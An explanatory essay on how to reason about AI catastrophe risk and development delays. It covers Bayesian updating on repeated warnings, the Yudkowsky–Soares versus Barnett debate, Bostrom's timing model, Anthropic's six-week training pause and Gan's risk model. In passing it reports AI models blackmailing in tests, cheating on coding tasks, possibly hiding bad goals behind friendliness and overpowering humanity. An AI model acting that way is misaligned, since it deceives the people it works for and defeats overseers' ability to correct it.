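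The same difficulty arises with AI. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" cannot each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Alexander had just rejected giving every scenario equal weight, but the 50% rule does the same thing with two scenarios. Some philosophers say that a person with no evidence should have a wide range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

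Alexander can give up the rule without losing his main point. His own estimate of 33% came from thinking about AI, not from total ignorance. Uncertainty doesn't justify putting the danger near zero or at 50%.

### Coffee and nuclear energy

In 2024 Alexander discussed a popular online argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. He compared it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. More charitably, he suggested that the coffee example might be meant to remind people of many needless panics, such as the one over violent video games. But an opponent can cite tobacco, leaded petrol and other dangers that people took too lightly. Neither set of examples helps without evidence about whether people more often exaggerate dangers or underestimate them.

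Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise in them before the revolutions of 1688 in England and 1789 in France, so the alarm about coffee houses was not clearly false.

Alexander then noticed that an argument he had liked had the same fault as the coffee argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about the dangers of AI, often mentions that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would release it. Alexander had considered this a useful warning to anyone who was sure that superintelligence was impossible. He now admitted that one mistaken claim of impossibility does not show that the next is mistaken, since some things, such as perpetual motion machines, really are impossible.

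Each example refutes only a claim of certainty. Rutherford's mistake is slightly more useful, because some people say that superintelligence is impossible, while hardly anyone thinks that every past fear was justified. Neither example helps someone decide whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 30%.

### Repeated warnings about a rising danger

People have warned about AI for years, and the worst has not happened. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander argued that this record proves less than it seems to. He imagined a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Sceptics make a similar complaint about people who worried about each new generation of AI, trained with ten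 times as much computing power as the last.

Whether the doctor should lose credibility depends on how likely she thought harm was, and "It might not be safe" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If she thought each dose had a 10% chance of doing harm, then by her estimate three safe doses in a row were 73% likely. If she thought the chance was 90%, they had a probability of one in a thousand, and the patient was right to stop trusting her estimates.

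One reader of the essay worked out how belief should change when a warning covers a fixed period. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, and each day is equally likely. As the days pass without incident, the probabilities change like this:

| Quiet days so far | Chance that it will happen at all | Chance that it will happen tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
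| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 999 | 9% | 9% |

A single quiet day hardly changes the estimate, but 990 of them reduce near-certainty to an even chance, and a starting estimate of 50% to 1%. The figures in the last column rise over the same period. After 990 quiet days, the believer should be much less sure that the event will ever happen, but about fifty times more worried about tomorrow than on the first day. Sceptics who point to a long quiet period and worriers who say the danger is closer than ever can therefore both be right.

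Other readers objected that warnings about AI can become impossible to refute. One asked how many safe doses it would take for the doctor to admit that the drug was harmless. Another compared the warnings to the biblical prophecy that nobody knows the day or the hour. The objection is sound whenever a warning has no end date. In the table, quiet days count against the belief only because the 1,000 days are running out. The passage of time doesn't weaken a claim that AI will be dangerous "eventually", so other people have no way to check it.

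A forecaster can avoid this by stating in advance how the risk is distributed. For a drug, that means giving a probability of harm for each range of doses. One reader pointed out that for AI it is not obvious whether to distribute the risk over years, computing power or amounts of training data. Any of the three would work, provided the forecaster does not switch to another once the range forecast for the first has passed without the predicted harm.

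### The demand for evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to have alien goals and kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.

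Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly by analogy with evolution. Nobody could have predicted that natural selection would give people a taste for ice cream, and they think it will be just as hard to predict what AI systems will want. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could alter only genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, whereas training an AI directly adjusts every connection in its network. The result, they say, should therefore match the training much more closely.

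Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence incidents such as AI models resorting to blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare and recognisably human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring about the danger, since a very powerful system with a human readiness to blackmail could do great harm.

Barnett and colleagues' main argument is that millions of people use AI every day in unfamiliar situations and almost never catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. We can dismiss that suspicion because long experience shows that colleagues hardly ever poison anyone, but we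 have no such experience with superintelligent AI.

The dispute is about how good a test present-day AI provides of whether training produces dangerous goals. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that AI trained in this way ends up with such goals. If the goals had a 90% chance of showing themselves by now, seeing no sign of them should lower the belief to 9%. If the chance was 10%, the belief should fall only to 47%. One critic of the essay argued for a low chance because no current model could survive without people or seize power, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by acting on them. That is plausible, but since Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, good behaviour should still lower the belief a little.

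Barnett and colleagues also expect ordinary trial and error to work. Engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing faults as they appeared, and AI companies have made their models much more obedient in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that trial and error will fail when AI becomes able to overpower humanity, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sudden change. They say that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems.

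This is Quiggin's "fix on failure" policy for the year 2000 bug, and it has the same weakness, because it works only while failures are small enough to repair. The length of the middle stage is therefore crucial. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it could be short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement or understanding, and that no company should let it do so.

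### Low starting probabilities

The philosopher David Thorstad finds the "time of perils" hypothesis very implausible. It holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries, perhaps because a safe superintelligence would protect it. Some people consider preventing extinction overwhelmingly important because they believe this hypothesis. If the risk never falls, surviving this century gives humanity relatively little extra time. Thorstad thinks that anyone who gives such a claim a substantial probability needs to argue for it extensively.

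The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that it isn't enough to show that the hypothesis is unlikely. If it is true, surviving this century might be worth, say, a million more centuries, and even a 1% chance of that is worth 10,000 centuries on average. Chappell also objected that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so neither side can treat its own view as the default and put the burden of proof on the other.

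Chappell's arithmetic is right, but it supports his side only if the probability is somewhere near 1%. At one in a billion, the same million centuries have an expected value of about a month. One participant in the debate parodied the use of 1% as a modest-sounding minimum by proposing a future "time of carols", in which everyone would be tied up and made to listen to Christmas songs. Another replied that the parody is far more specific than the time of perils, that nobody has ever argued for it, and that people will always have reason to want a low risk of extinction. Those are good reasons to think the time of perils much more likely than the time of carols, but they don't establish a probability for either. Even if Thorstad's doubt is justified, extinction would kill everyone alive today, which is still a reason for caution.

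Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a way to decide who should have to make the case for or against allowing a technology. Regulators can wrongly stop a safe technology or wrongly allow a dangerous one. If wrongly stopping it would do far less damage than wrongly allowing it, they should stop it without waiting for proof. If wrongly stopping it would do far more damage, they should allow it. In between, they should wait and monitor, for example by permitting small supervised trials. This middle range exists only if scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones to some degree. It disappears when people don't trust the science at all, and then a slight difference in how they weigh the two errors is enough to divide them over whether to ban the technology or allow it.

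### The deaths that delay would allow

Delaying superintelligence may lead to deaths that it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play that game is safe.

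Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, then raises average life expectancy if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true as long as x is below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, and it falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years. An average also does not show how unequal the outcomes are, since at a risk close to 97% almost everyone would lose decades of life for a small chance of a very long one.

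The choice is seldom between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to delay superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the people alive today die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, and we ignore the extra year that everyone else lives before it arrives, a rough calculation shows that a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers a 20% risk to below about 19.4%. A 1% risk would have to fall to about 0.25%, which is much harder.

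Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern. It is usually best to launch immediately when the initial risk is low, and typically best to wait a few years when it is higher. Very slow safety research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast research favours a short delay because the work is soon done. Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

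These results are based only on the interests of people alive now. Bostrom cites his earlier work showing that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement about timing may therefore be about whose interests to count.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He called for slower progress. On 30 November, he revealed that Anthropic had put this into practice (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

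Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks a large sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

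The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated the effect the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one:

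| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are claims about how much a particular delay achieves, and unlike "take the plunge" or "remember the Titanic", they rest on a model that other people can check. The six-week delay achieved little if it was meant to postpone dangerous AI, since it did so by only two or three days, but Amodei's stated aim was to make one model safer and harder to steal. The claims are still incomplete, because neither he nor Lifland estimates how much the six weeks reduced the chance of a disaster, which is needed to weigh the delay's benefit against its drawbacks.

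### What extra time could achieve

Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, and the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They disagree partly about how much researchers can improve safety in a given time. Gan (2026) builds an economic model around that unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

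In Gan's main scenario, a regulator makes two promises. The chance of losing control of AI must stay below roughly 1% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake. Without protection, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay the regulator has 30 months and may be able to keep both promises. But if safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both.

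Gan suggests doing only safety research at first and then following the original development schedule. In the model, computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can use many of the others for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

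The plan looks so favorable partly because of the 75% figure, which is the AI Futures Project's own judgment. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5%, a proportional reduction would lower it to about 0.5%. The plan may still be worth the same sacrifice, but its benefit would be less than a tenth as large.

### Waiting in a race

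Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but rivals also react to one another. Uncertainty usually encourages firms to postpone investments they cannot reverse, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this can fail in a race to build AI with general human abilities. A disaster caused by one company's AI would hit its competitors just as hard. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway therefore avoids little of the danger by waiting, and it gives up the prize. This remains true however bad the disaster would be, so both companies may rush towards an outcome that neither wants.

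An agreement could change the incentives by making each side's restraint depend on the other's. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first. He favours legal limits on the pace of AI development at home, along with talks with China.

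Cowen was sure in 2023 that international cooperation was not an option. Amodei notes that by the autumn of 2026 the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is some evidence against Cowen's prediction, though a hotline requires much less of either country than a pause would.
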